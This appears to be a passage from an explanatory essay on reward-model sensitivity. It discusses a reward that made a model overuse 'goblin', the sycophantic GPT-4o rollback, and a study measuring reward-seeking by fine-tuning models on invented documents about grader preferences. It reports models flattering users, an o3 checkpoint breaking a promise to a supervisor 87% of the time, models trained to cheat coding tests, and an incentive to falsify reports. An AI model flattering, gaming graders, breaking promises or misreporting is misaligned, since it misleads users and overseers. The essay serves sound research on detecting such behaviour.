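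The score comparison and the timing make the Nerdy reward a convincing cause, but OpenAI's account doesn't include enough information to calculate a sensitivity. The 76.2 percent is the share of datasets in which the score difference was positive, and it doesn't measure how large the difference was. OpenAI also doesn't report a run that left out only this reward, so the separate contributions of the reward, the instructions and the recycled training data remain unknown.

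### What could have caught the habit beforehand

The comparison OpenAI ran afterwards would also have worked before training, on responses from the reference policy. But someone would have needed a reason to test those words, or had to test every word. With tens of thousands of words, many would by chance appear to raise the reward. Rare words also give little data. Suppose one response in a thousand mentions a goblin and the reward model adds 0.2 for it. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy would mention goblins in 0.73 percent of responses, about seven times as often, but a pool of 1,000 reference responses would contain only about one example from which to estimate the bonus.

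Experimenters can get around the shortage of examples by editing responses, for instance by replacing "a little bug" with "a little goblin" in many of them and scoring both versions. *RewardExplainer* (2026) partly automates the search for a reward model's preferences by proposing explanations for its choices and testing them on edited responses. From 50 pairs of responses, it identified six mechanisms that a policy might exploit. This method would probably have had a fair chance of finding a general preference for whimsical metaphors, and a smaller chance of finding one for goblins in particular.

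An exhaustive search is possible if the responses are short enough. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) ranks every possible one-token response to a prompt under ten public reward models. Researchers can run this search without first suspecting particular responses, but a word that scores well alone may not score well inside a metaphor, and vice versa.

None of these checks would have shown that the habit would spread beyond the Nerdy personality. To detect that, OpenAI would have needed to do short pilot runs with and without the new reward, then compare word frequencies on prompts with and without the Nerdy instructions. Repeating the runs with different seeds would have shown which changes exceeded the baseline variation. A pilot could still have missed the loop through later training data, because that loop takes more than one generation of models to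 develop.

OpenAI compared scores for "goblin" because the model was already overusing the word, and it has not published the same comparison for words that stayed rare. A case chosen because it went wrong can help identify what to measure, but it cannot show that the measurement predicts failures. If the Nerdy reward favored 600 words equally strongly and only the six creature names in the account spread, a warning based on the score difference would have been right 1 percent of the time. To estimate the warning's precision, OpenAI would have to include the words that the reward favored but the model never overused.

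### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update to all users over April 24 and 25, 2025. By Sunday, April 27, it could see that the model was flattering users, validating their doubts and encouraging impulsive actions. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the behavior to too much focus on short-term feedback.

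In a longer account in May, OpenAI wrote that the update combined the new reward from thumbs ratings with changes to memory and recent data, each of which had looked beneficial when tested separately. Its early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward and so tipped the model toward sycophancy.

If that is right, measuring sensitivity to one change at a time would have missed the problem. Testing all combinations of three changes takes eight training conditions, or 24 runs with three seeds each. A design with fewer runs would train with all the changes, then with each one left out in turn.

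The tests before launch also depended partly on the signal causing trouble. OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users and looked at measures such as thumbs ratings and side-by-side preferences. If people tend to give agreeable answers a thumbs-up, a model trained on thumbs ratings should do well on a test that counts them. The test therefore probably shared the reward's errors.

The only warning came from some expert testers, who said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone. OpenAI launched it anyway because the user data looked good, and later called this the wrong decision. It has since promised to add sycophancy tests to its deployment process and to treat behavior problems as reasons to block a launch.

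Neither post gives the weight of the thumbs reward, the method for turning ratings into scores, or the weights of the other rewards before and after. Neither reports a measured rate of sycophancy for either version or results from runs that left out one change. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a small change in the reward caused a large change in behavior, or whether the change in the reward was also large. The case supports testing combinations of rewards and using independent checks, but it gives no evidence on whether a sensitivity ranking would have identified the prompts that went wrong.

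### Changing what a model believes its grader wants

A trained model may also respond to a reward that it only believes exists. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behavior depends on its beliefs about what a grader rewards. The study was a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research.

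Telling a model about the grader in the prompt doesn't work well, because the model may suspect a test. The researchers instead fine-tuned it on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, that describe the grader's preferences as fact. If the documents mention only the grader, a change in behavior is ambiguous, since the model may infer that users want the same thing. So the documents also give another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, the opposite preference. A second copy of the model learns the reverse. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), OpenAI's shorter account of the work, defines the result for a behavior f as

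grader gap = rate of f when the grader wants f and the other party doesn't − rate of f when the preferences are reversed.

If a model writes a certain kind of code 80 percent of the time when the grader prefers it and 30 percent of the time when the other party prefers it, the gap is 50 points. A positive gap means the model tends to follow the grader's preference over the other party's.

The researchers applied the method to four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training. On coding style, such as the choice between single and double quotation marks, the gap in favor of the grader grew during reinforcement learning, while the gaps between other parties changed much less. They then compared the earliest and latest checkpoints on a task in which the model promises a supervisor not to use a certain tool but can't finish the task without it. The table shows how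 often each checkpoint broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader wants the task finished, leadership wants honesty | Preferences reversed | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87 percent rate before it saw any documents. Most of its gap therefore comes from the reversed condition, in which it became much more honest when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. The uncertainty intervals reflect about 300 attempts per condition and don't include variation between fine-tuning runs. A second task, which gives the model an incentive to falsify a report, showed a similar difference between the checkpoints.

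To validate the method, Højmark and colleagues tested two models that Redwood Research, another safety organization, had trained to cheat on coding tests. The average gap for one coding style rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5. They also trained three models to please a known party, and the method usually identified the right party. But the model trained to please users slightly favored the grader on three of four tasks. A small gap is hard to interpret because the model may not have recalled the documents during the task.

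Measuring policy sensitivity requires changing the training reward. The reward-seeking test instead changes a belief and leaves the earlier training as it was, so it can't give a sensitivity per unit of reward because there is no reward perturbation to divide by.

A model can be sensitive to small changes in its training reward without being sensitive to its beliefs about the grader, and the reverse is also possible. A policy that learned to mention goblins from a slight bonus was sensitive to the training reward, but it may keep mentioning them whatever it believes about its grader. A reward-seeking model may change its behavior as soon as it believes the grader's preferences have changed, even if its training reward never did. Fine-tuning a goblin-prone model on documents about graders who dislike creature metaphors would help show whether it mentions goblins out of habit or because it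 believes graders reward it, though nobody appears to have published that experiment.

Højmark and colleagues suggest that a rising grader gap during training could give early warning of reward hacking, but say this needs further testing. The two cheating models can't test this because the researchers already knew that both cheated. To test whether the gap predicts cheating, researchers could measure it at an early checkpoint for many kinds of task, record the ranking, continue training, and then use an independent check for cheating on all of them.
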